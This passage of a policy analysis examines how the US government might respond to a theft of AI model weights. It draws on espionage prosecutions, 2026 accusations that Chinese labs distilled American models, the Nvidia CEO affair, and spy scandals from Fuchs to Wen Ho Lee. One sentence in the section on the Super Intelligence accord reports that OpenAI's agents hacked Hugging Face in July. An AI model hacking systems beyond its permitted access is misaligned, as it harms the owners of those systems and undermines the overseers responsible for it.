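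Prosecutors sometimes leave the foreign state out of the charges. In February 2026 they charged three Silicon Valley engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, with trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. The engineers had allegedly sent secrets about processors to Iran. Another engineer, named Gong, had written in applications to Chinese talent programmes that the chips he proposed to develop had military uses such as radar, according to the Department of Justice. He was sentenced to nearly four years, also for trade-secret theft. If prosecutors can get a substantial sentence without proving anything about a foreign government, they have little reason to take on the extra burden.

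South Korean and Taiwanese laws list technologies of national importance and punish taking them abroad more heavily than ordinary theft, whoever receives them. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about the most advanced chips of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. The company alleged to have benefited, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese. Prosecutors in these cases did not have to prove that a hostile government was involved. Such a law makes convictions easier, but the convictions reveal less about who was behind the theft. American legislators could adopt one for model weights fairly quickly after a theft, and it would score 1 on the reorganisation scale.

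### The China Initiative

The Department of Justice began its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, trade-secret theft and hacking, but many of the cases were against academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. The department argued that this concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research. According to the American Institute of Physics, critics said prosecutors were pursuing people who had at worst made minor administrative errors.

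Anming Hu, a nanotechnology expert at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to stand trial. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding NASA by hiding his work for a university in Beijing. An FBI witness admitted that agents had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. By then the government had arrested at least 16 academic scientists under the initiative, and critics saw clear racial undertones in the arrests. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

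The Justice Department's China Initiative lasted a little over three years, and failures in court helped end it. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments replaced part of it with a joint strike force on exports of sensitive technology, a narrower unit that focuses more on goods than on people. Suspicion that prosecutors treat cases involving China differently continued after the programme ended. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

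A theft of weights by a Chinese-born engineer would revive this argument. Officials who wanted to vet AI laboratory staff would cite the theft, and their opponents would cite Hu's case. The laboratories employ many Chinese-born researchers and would probably resist any rule based on national origin, though they might accept one that applied to everyone.

### How long a verdict takes

| Defendant | Charges or arrest | Outcome | Time taken |
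|---|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu | February 2020 | Acquitted, September 2021 | 19 months |
| Linwei Ding | March 2024 | Convicted, January 2026; acquitted of espionage that August | 22 months, then 7 more |
| Xu Yanjun | April 2018 | Convicted, November 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| Fujian Jinhua | Autumn 2018 | Acquitted, February 2024 | More than 5 years |
| Pangang | Around 2011 | Charges dropped during trial | About 15 years |

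If Kingdon is right that a policy window closes soon after a crisis, the window would close before any court settled who stole a model's weights. Prosecutors can bring charges much sooner, as they did ten weeks after Google's discovery, and the press would probably treat a government's indictment as attribution. But Ding's first indictment did not mention a foreign state, and the later version that did failed on that point.

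Someone who stole weights over the internet from an office in Shanghai would probably never appear in court. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking companies to steal commercial secrets, and they have never stood trial. Such an indictment can contain useful names, dates and technical evidence, but no defence lawyer has challenged any of it in court.

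The defendants tried in court are not representative of all thieves. Ding used his own account, told investors whose technology he would copy and posed for photographs. A careful insider, or a trained officer who stayed in their own country, is less likely to end up in court, so court cases probably make thefts look more amateurish and less connected to governments than they are. Intelligence agencies can also have reasons to avoid a trial, because a defendant can challenge their evidence. A government that knew from an intercepted call who had the weights might therefore make its accusation outside court, as American agencies did against Chinese AI companies in 2026.

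## The accusations of 2026: distillation by Chinese firms and the Nvidia affair

Two episodes in 2026 were similar enough to a theft of weights to test parts of the argument. In the first, American agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. The second concerned an alleged affair between the head of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and a businesswoman whom American officials linked to Chinese intelligence. Neither episode involved weights and neither is over, but in both, officials suspected that the Chinese state played some part, and the government's response is partly visible.

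### How the distillation accusations grew

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who spread the requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

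That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look odd for a keen customer. Anthropic noticed the pattern across accounts. Tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts targeted the same narrow ability, and groups of accounts shared payment methods and timing. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

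The evidence is better than in most break-ins, because a distiller has to send every request through the victim's own servers. But it comes from the victim, Anthropic, which argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it has long supported. The evidence also implicates only companies. Anthropic mentioned the Communist Party's control over some Chinese laboratories but did not claim that the Party had ordered any of the distillation. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total, while MiniMax accounted for over 13 million.

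The accusation was also harder to explain to the public than a burglary. In testimony submitted to the Senate in April, AI policy specialist Helen Toner (2026) pointed out that academics and other researchers distil the big companies' models too. Most people in the field accept this as long as nobody uses the result to build a competing product. The alleged wrong lies in the fake accounts and the commercial use.

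The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He did not name specific Chinese models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander".

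The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the allegations against each firm. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, arguing that the figure left out the cost of the distilled data. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

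The agencies were far more cautious about the state's role, writing only that the Chinese government was probably aware. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlighted this contrast, since agencies that could list which model each company had targeted would presumably have said more about Beijing if they had known more, though they might have held back to protect a source. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

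### What the agencies did about distillation

In April, Kratsios had promised that the government would share intelligence with American companies, tighten cooperation among them, help develop countermeasures and explore action against those responsible, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. The September advisory made some progress on the first three. The agencies told companies to look for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses a human would take, and to share suspicious addresses and timings with each other. A company that suspects distillation can quietly vary its answers, limit the reasoning it shows or switch the customer to a weaker model.

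The government left the response largely to the companies. It also advised them to give worse service to customers they suspected but had proved nothing against. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing their service had been made worse.

Neither the memo nor the advisory created a legal duty, a penalty or an office. According to The Next Web, such complaints take the form of a technical advisory shortly before officials start discussing sanctions. Sanctions could hurt the six companies badly, but the Commerce and Treasury departments can already impose them, so the security institutions would stay as they are. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in October because of the Ding case. In the autumn, Chinese laboratories also began to feel tighter limits on renting American chips abroad. These limits affect companies that the agencies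 accused of distillation, but Washington was restricting China's access to chips years before the accusations.

Diplomacy may explain part of the restraint. The memo came shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing and the advisory shortly before talks with China on AI security, which Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* gives as the probable reason for the timing. An accusation is useful in a negotiation mainly before the punishment is imposed. This is a guess about motives, and the timing could be a coincidence, since the US had so many meetings with China that year. But a government that discovered a theft of weights would also have to weigh punishing it immediately against keeping the threat of punishment for negotiations.

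### Nvidia's chief executive resigns and returns

On 29 October 2026, *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) relayed a report, which cited American officials, that Nvidia's chief executive had met several times with Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that bought Nvidia's chips.

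The government had known about Alice Huang for months. According to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, drafted a classified memo in the spring summarising what American intelligence had on her, including intercepted communications. The vice president, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the director of the CIA and other senior officials received it, and Rubio also briefed the president. Trump still presented Jensen Huang with the National Medal of Science on 8 October. If officials acted on the memo, that did not become public before the press report.

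Events then moved quickly, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* gives most of the dates, some of them from Nvidia's stock-market filings:

- 8 November: Jensen Huang told employees in an email that he had been unfaithful to his wife.
- 11 November: the board accepted his resignation, which Nvidia announced the next day.
- 12 November: Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the FBI was investigating reports that Alice Huang had worked for the Chinese government. The Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy.
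- 17 November: Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back.
- 22 November: the directors voted unanimously to bring him back, and announced it the following day.

Trump had campaigned for the reversal. He posted that he hoped the board would rehire Huang, and the news site Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for it. Trump told CNBC that he had been represented at the meeting, but would not say whether he had joined it himself. Vice President JD Vance also pressed the board that weekend, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

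Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* quotes Nvidia's statement that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had left the board confident that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk. Nvidia did not name the officials or disclose what they had said. The assurances covered Jensen Huang and not Alice Huang, so they did not formally contradict the investigation. But the White House had evidently decided not to wait for the investigators, even though on the day of the vote the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, was asking television viewers to let them finish, according to The Straits Times' *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*.

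### The briefing and the hearings

On 24 November, American intelligence officials briefed staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees for two hours. CBS News, citing people familiar with the briefing, reports that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) since at least the spring of 2025. The officials had no indication to date that anyone had specifically tasked her with collecting information on Jensen Huang, or that she had passed on anything of significant value. They thought the MSS might have been watching her, and that it had sought information from her after the affair began. Kang Wei, who is believed to be her husband, had more extensive ties to the service.

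The New York Times' account, as retold in Tom's Hardware's *Husband of Jensen Huang's mistress has much more significant Chinese intelligence connections*, is less reassuring. In this version, too, the officials had no evidence that she started the affair on orders from China. But they would not dispute that she had passed intelligence to the MSS during it, and they said that Kang Wei had at times been an MSS asset. Both accounts can be true if she told the MSS something but none of it mattered much. The people who described the briefing may also have stressed different parts of it.

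Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services when asked, so an executive who answers an MSS officer's questions about her travels might be an agent, a reluctant source or a target. The committees wanted to see Rubio's memo but did not get it. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy. Megaspeed denies breaking export laws and says that Huang left the company last year.

Jensen Huang then testified twice, to House members behind closed doors on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Asked whether her interest in him had raised any red flags, he answered, "No red flags." He conceded that he had told neither the board nor the government about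 the relationship.

Much of the questioning was about chips. Huang acknowledged that smugglers had brought computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too long for Nvidia to follow. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in 2025 after Nvidia staff could not inspect all the boxes at a data centre, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed is now on an American blocklist too. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to the House committees on 2 December, and lawmakers told reporters afterwards that he had contradicted Huang (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

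So a suspicion of espionage turned within five weeks into an inquiry about export controls. That was probably the easier subject for Congress, since smuggled computers are physical objects that inspectors can count and lawmakers already had bills to deal with them. Two of these, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, predate the affair and would tighten controls on chip exports. Both have support in both parties, and members want to act before the end of the year. As Kingdon's theory roughly predicts, the crisis revived proposals that were already waiting. Nobody seems to have had a bill ready on foreign intelligence services approaching the heads of AI companies.

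Nvidia has so far changed more than the government has. Its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, the company is looking for a chief compliance officer, and it now requires customers to use software that tracks its chips. Nvidia made these concessions while under investigation and may not keep them once the investigation ends.

### How the two affairs score

| | Distillation | Nvidia |
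|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Partial: officials named companies and described their methods, but called the state's awareness only "likely" | Partial: officials described contacts with the MSS, but not an operation that it ran |
| Measurable loss | Absent: counts of accounts, exchanges and tokens | Absent for secrets; partial if a fall in the share price counts |
| Public alarm | Absent or barely partial | Partial: weeks of headlines and anger in both parties |
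| Reorganisation scale | 0, judged on the memo and the advisory | 0 as of 3 December; 1 if Congress passes a chip bill |

Some of these scores are debatable. The "billions of tokens" in the distillation accusations measure what the Chinese companies received, though someone could argue that they are a measured loss. UK AISI's hacking tests cost less than a dollar per million tokens, and answers alone might cost 30 times as much, so the laboratories would sell a billion tokens for somewhere between $1,000 and $30,000. If distillation did harm worth worrying about, it was to the American lead, which the advisory's token counts do not measure.

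The 0 for distillation could also be too low. Counting official recommendations as rules would raise it to 1, as would a statute against distillation.

In the Nvidia affair, the company's market value fell by $1.5 trillion according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, and by more than $1.3 trillion over a month according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. Hardly any of this loss can reflect stolen secrets. The shares rose by 31 per cent on the day Nvidia announced Huang's return, which suggests that investors had mainly been pricing in his absence and the investigations.

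The fall in Nvidia's share price did influence the government, but it pushed officials towards reassuring investors. According to The Korea Times, Trump has acknowledged that worry about a falling stock market helped prompt his support for Huang, and CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* cites officials who gave the same explanation. This counts against the idea that a measurable loss makes a security shock more likely. If a theft of weights wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off a listed laboratory's value, the quickest way to recover some of that money might be for the White House to announce that the problem was under control. A loss measured in months of lead would put less pressure on officials to calm investors.

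It is also hard to know which part of the Nvidia affair alarmed people. The story involved a suspected spy, adultery, one of the world's most valuable companies and the president's friendship with its chief executive. A less sensational theft with the same consequences for security would probably have left the front pages sooner. A theft of model weights might be less sensational, unless the thief was famous.

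### What prompted the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government changed some of its arrangements for AI in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Clayton. The documents suggest a cause other than espionage, though espionage is possible, since a secret memo on Alice Huang had been circulating for months and the distillation advisory was less than a month old.

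The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording of the four layers of checks that the companies agreed to in the accord: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies promise to prevent hacking only by the models themselves, such as the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. None of the four layers concerns foreign spies or the protection of weights.

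The sequence of events also points to safety concerns. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an appeal to slow the development of the most capable models. In mid-September Trump announced an "AI Force", which the introduction to Lee's *Dark models* (2026) describes as his response to such statements from industry leaders. He met the heads of the largest AI companies at the end of September, signed the accord with them, and opened his announcement of the Super Intelligence Force by presenting it as the next step after the accord (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). As background, Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that some researchers' warnings that AI could kill humans within a decade had alarmed lawmakers in both parties.

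Competition with China also mattered. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump made American leadership the Force's first task. But worrying about falling behind is different from worrying about theft, and it tends to favour fewer restrictions on the laboratories.

The best evidence that espionage helped cause the Force's creation is in its charter. According to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Cybernews, the panel will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen its response. A theft of weights would presumably count as a breach, and the head of American intelligence leads the panel. But his colleagues are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, and the president also wants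 the Force to coordinate with consumers and religious groups. A government that mainly feared Chinese spies would probably have included the FBI among the leaders. The public part of the Nvidia affair can't have been a cause, because the first press report came 25 days after Trump announced the Force.

The Force scores 2 on the reorganisation scale only if a temporary panel counts as a new office, which is a generous reading. It has no new powers because it must work within existing authorities, and its first product is a report due after 120 days. The accord scores 0 because it is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. Its signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify" the steps later. The executive order that Trump signed the same day mainly told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial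 Intelligence" wherever the law allows (STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026)).

Still, the safety scare led to a panel within weeks, while the two affairs with a Chinese connection had led to nothing comparable by early December. This may be partly because the heads of the laboratories were asking for some kind of action and the government gave up almost nothing in the accord. A serious response to the two affairs would have meant confronting Beijing or, in Nvidia's case, the president's friend.

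### Two unfinished cases under one president

These two cases refute a simple version of the argument. American agencies accused Chinese companies by name of taking AI capabilities, and the country spent weeks discussing a suspected Chinese agent at the top of its AI industry, but no rapid reorganisation followed in either case. The cases are not a test of the version with three conditions, because neither involved a measured loss from the alleged spying and officials did not say in either that Beijing had ordered anything.

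Both also happened under a president with unusual ties to Nvidia. Huang testified that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang's Return*, in The New Republic, a magazine hostile to Trump, reports that the president's stake in Nvidia has grown greatly in the past couple of years. Another president might have left the board's first decision alone, but it isn't obvious that one would have created a new agency. The caution about distillation has little to do with Trump's friendships, since intelligence analysts hedge under every president.

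The scores could change within months. Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Elizabeth Warren will become chair of the Banking Committee. At the hearing, she called the Nvidia affair "a huge national security scandal". The current chairman, the Republican Tim Scott, does not think the change of control has to stop the committee from issuing subpoenas to Nvidia's directors. Clayton's report should arrive around the beginning of February 2027. If it recommends requiring laboratories to report breaches to a federal agency, that requirement would close part of the gap that California and New York left when they limited their reporting rules to thefts that injure someone.

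## Spy scandals that were followed by new agencies or powers

The American government did little about distillation or Alice Huang, but it created new agencies or powers after the atomic spies of the 1940s, Aldrich Ames's betrayal of the CIA's Soviet agents, the suspected thefts from nuclear laboratories in 1999 and the theft of federal personnel records in 2015. These cases were picked because reform followed, so they can't show how often a scandal leads to reform. They are useful for separating the changes a scandal caused from those that officials had wanted for years and could suddenly get through.

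### Gouzenko and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out with documents showing that Soviet military intelligence had agents inside the Canadian government. Another agent was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian side of the wartime atomic project, who had given his Soviet contact secret information and samples of uranium. The documents came from the embassy's files, so there was little doubt which state was responsible.

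Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, hoped to settle the spy case without the public hearing of it, and he kept it quiet for five months. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, leaked it to the press in February 1946. Groves wasn't very worried about the loss, since he had kept the Canadians away from whatever he considered important, but the news was useful against the scientists lobbying for less secrecy.

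Nobody seems to have quantified the loss. The report of Canada's royal commission (Government of Canada, 1946) devotes six of its roughly 700 pages to evaluating what the agents handed over. Canadian Mysteries' *Cold War launched* dates Canada's public hysteria about communist spies to February 1946, four years before Senator Joseph McCarthy became famous in the United States.

Congress was already arguing about who should control atomic energy. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon had proposed a bill that would have created a civilian commission and left basic research free of controls. In April 1946, two months after the leak, senators added a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about atomic weapons and atomic power. The House then required the FBI to investigate everyone with access to such data, and made death the maximum penalty for betraying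 it. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

Wellerstein thinks the spy scare made McMahon and his allies change their position. He adds that the scientists' movement was losing momentum by then, and that its members mainly wanted a law that prevented complete military control. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist gives the spies a smaller role. He writes that Congress already thought the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information, and that the news from Canada reinforced that worry.

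The spy scandal did not lead to the Atomic Energy Commission, which McMahon had proposed before the public heard of Gouzenko. Nor did it lead to Congress's powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose origin the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* traces to the explosion of the first bombs. The Act scores 3 on the reorganisation scale, but the parts that resulted from the scandal, the harsher secrecy rules and the FBI's new vetting role, probably account for only a 1 or a 2. The scandal had that much influence partly because the bill was still in committee when the story broke. A year later, opponents of these changes could have said that the matter was settled.

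### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944 to 1946 and gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. American codebreakers found him in wartime Soviet cables. AFSA (1950), a summary by the Armed Forces Security Agency, the forerunner of the NSA, records that the FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949. The cables were too secret to use in court, so the British needed a confession, which Fuchs signed on 27 January 1950. Investigators could perhaps have caught him earlier, because Time's *Worse Than Murder* reported that his name was in a notebook among the Canadian spy papers and that for a long time nobody thought to connect it with him.

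Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January, four days after the confession, but *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that he learned of the espionage only the day after his announcement. The case did help to push him into issuing a second, secret order on 10 March, telling officials to prepare for production before scientists knew whether the bomb would work. It was one cause among several, including a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve in a war. McMahon's committee also read the full confession for the first time on 10 March, as the newspaper report *Senator McMahon "Shocked"* describes.

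In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by one to two years, according to the press report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. If Dean was right, the American lead would have been five or six years without Fuchs's spying, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

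Senator Millard Tydings was almost certainly wrong to suggest that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union "perhaps a year or more" on the hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. Fuchs knew only the early design, and within a year of Truman's decision, calculations had shown that, in Bethe's words, "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had privately doubted the value of Fuchs's information two weeks before the March order. The government therefore hurried partly because it believed in a loss that had not happened.

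Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, also faced questions about the loss. According to Hansard (1951), the record of Parliament, he replied that an exact account of what each side had known would be very difficult, and might itself give information away. Officials trying to value stolen weights could make the same excuse, sometimes truthfully.

After the news about Fuchs came out, American opinion moved towards negotiation in the same weeks that Truman was secretly speeding up the hydrogen bomb programme. In a poll that ended on 2 February, the day before the news, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow before going ahead with the bomb. By March, 68 per cent wanted to seek international control first and 23 per cent did not. The two polls may not be strictly comparable, and people were also learning what a hydrogen bomb could do.

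No new American security agency followed. Congress passed the Internal Security Act, which was aimed at communists, over Truman's veto in September 1950, but by then the Korean War had begun. The most damaging spy case of the period affected the weapons programme more than it affected counterintelligence agencies. A president who responded to a theft of weights by speeding up AI development would be reacting in much the same way.

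Britain changed its vetting more slowly. Since 1948 the government had moved communists and fascists off secret work, but it checked people mainly by looking up their names in the files of MI5, the domestic security service. After the Fuchs case, officials planned "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's life and character. It began around the start of 1952, after American pressure and after two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow in May 1951.

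Fuchs also harmed the alliance with Britain. The 1946 Act had already cut Britain off from most American atomic information, though British scientists had helped build the bomb, and McMahon later said he had not known how much they had contributed. By late 1949 the United States, Britain and Canada were negotiating a closer partnership. Fuchs's arrest ended hopes of one, and close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958. A theft of AI model weights could do similar harm, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If a foreign state got a Gemini model through that office, Congress might well blame British vetting.

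### How far weights resemble an atomic secret

Stealing weights, like stealing a bomb design, helps a rival catch up faster, but it is less of a gamble. The Soviet Union would have wasted years on a design that couldn't work if it had followed Fuchs's hydrogen-bomb notes. Someone with a copy of a model can run it and see how good it is, so a government would be less likely than Tydings was to overestimate the thief's gain. Weights also lose their value much faster. The plutonium bomb design was as useful to Moscow in 1949 as it had been in 1945, while a model's advantage over its rivals may last half a year.

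The biggest difference between the atomic secrets of 1946 and AI model weights is who owns them. In 1946 the government owned the bomb factories and already ran the strictest secrecy system in the country's history. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, but this took little from anyone because, as Wellerstein notes, the industry was already nationalised in all but name. Today's model weights belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have shareholders, paying customers and foreign staff. To copy the 1946 Act, Congress would have to take property from these companies, or at least control over it, and they would sue.

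Congress could copy the secrecy clause without taking ownership. Restricted data is "born classified", or secret from the moment somebody creates it, and Quist points out that this applies even to information the government neither owns nor controls. A similar law could make the weights of any model above some capability level secret as soon as training ends. But Wellerstein thinks the atomic version is probably unconstitutional, and the government has had trouble the few times it has tried to enforce that rule against private people.

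A better precedent might be the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence and opened some restricted data to firms whose staff had security clearances. Under a similar law, a laboratory could keep its business and its model, but the government would decide who could have access to the weights. However, the Act came four years after Fuchs's arrest, and its main purpose was to loosen the government's monopoly so that industry could develop nuclear power.

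### Aldrich Ames and the duty to tell the FBI

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in Soviet counter-intelligence, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985. He exposed Soviet citizens who were secretly working for American intelligence, and at least ten of them were executed as a result, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* reports that he also compromised more than 100 operations and passed on thousands of pages of classified documents.

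The CIA soon noticed that its agents in Moscow were disappearing, but it took nearly nine years to catch the man responsible. The FBI arrested Ames on 21 February 1994 on charges of spying for Russia and the former Soviet Union (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*, 1994). He pleaded guilty that April, so within ten weeks of the arrest the public knew who the spy was, which state he had worked for and how many people had died. No other case here met the conditions of attribution and loss as fully or as quickly.

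In March the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the CIA's director, James Woolsey, had quickly announced several inquiries, including a damage assessment. The Senate agreed to hold off on its own investigation because the Justice Department feared that it would endanger the prosecution. If the FBI had arrested an insider for stealing model weights, legislators could likewise be asked to wait.

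President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 24 on 3 May, ten weeks after the arrest. It created a national counter-intelligence centre and a board to set policy across the agencies, and it put an FBI officer in charge of the CIA unit that hunts for spies. In October Congress passed a law requiring the head of any agency to tell the FBI immediately of signs that classified information might have reached a foreign power. The law also gave investigators access to the financial records of people with clearances and allowed a secret court to approve searches of homes in spy cases. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight Over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls the law the most significant counter-intelligence legislation Congress had ever passed, though the committee was praising its own work.

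That clearly scores 2 on the reorganisation scale, and it took under eight months. Most of the ideas predated the Ames case, though. In 1988, after being slow to share its suspicions with the FBI in an earlier case, the CIA had agreed to share them, but it largely failed to do so with Ames. In 1990 an outside panel recommended giving investigators access to financial records, and senators drafted a bill that did not pass. The Ames case led Congress to make sharing a legal duty and to revive the bill. Without the case, Congress might have taken many more years to pass either.

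Most of the reform after the Ames case happened before anyone outside government knew the full loss. The damage assessment came out in late 1995 and still shocked legislators who thought they knew what to expect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA*. Ten deaths had been enough to prompt reform because everyone could understand them. The damage from stolen weights would probably be reported as months of lost lead, which is harder to be angry about.

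The 1994 reporting duty applies only to the executive branch, so it would not require an AI laboratory to report the theft of its weights. Congress could, with a short amendment, extend the duty to companies that hold frontier models, and this is probably the fastest change it could make after a theft. But a reporting duty doesn't ensure that spies are caught. The 1994 reform gave the FBI the lead role in finding traitors while one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, was selling secrets to Moscow, and he was not caught until 2001.

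### The nuclear laboratories and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave American intelligence a document containing accurate details of the W-88, then the most modern American nuclear warhead. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed him, which left analysts wondering why Beijing wanted them to see the document. Investigators decided that the details had come from Los Alamos and suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there, although many people at other sites had also had access to the same information.

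The New York Times broke the story on 6 March 1999, and the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear laboratories, fired Lee two days later. In April the intelligence agencies concluded that spying had probably speeded up China's weapons programme, but they could not say by how much. In May a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a declassified report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads. The report gave no estimate of the damage to the United States in years or money.

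Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review security in the laboratories, and a panel led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, reported after 90 days. The board described the Energy Department as science at its best and "security of secrets at its worst". According to the Arms Control Association, the panel's main proposal was to move nuclear weapons work into a new, semi-autonomous organisation. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the panel proposed this because the department had resisted a 1998 presidential order to tighten security and was still resisting it.

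The U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000) records that four Senate committees held a joint hearing on the report in June. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, wanted to keep control by adding an under-secretary, and urged the senators not to build a "Berlin Wall" between science and defence at the laboratories. AIP judged that he changed no minds. On 5 October, seven months after the newspaper story, Clinton signed a defence bill that created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). He told Richardson to run the new agency himself, which for a while defeated much of the agency's purpose.

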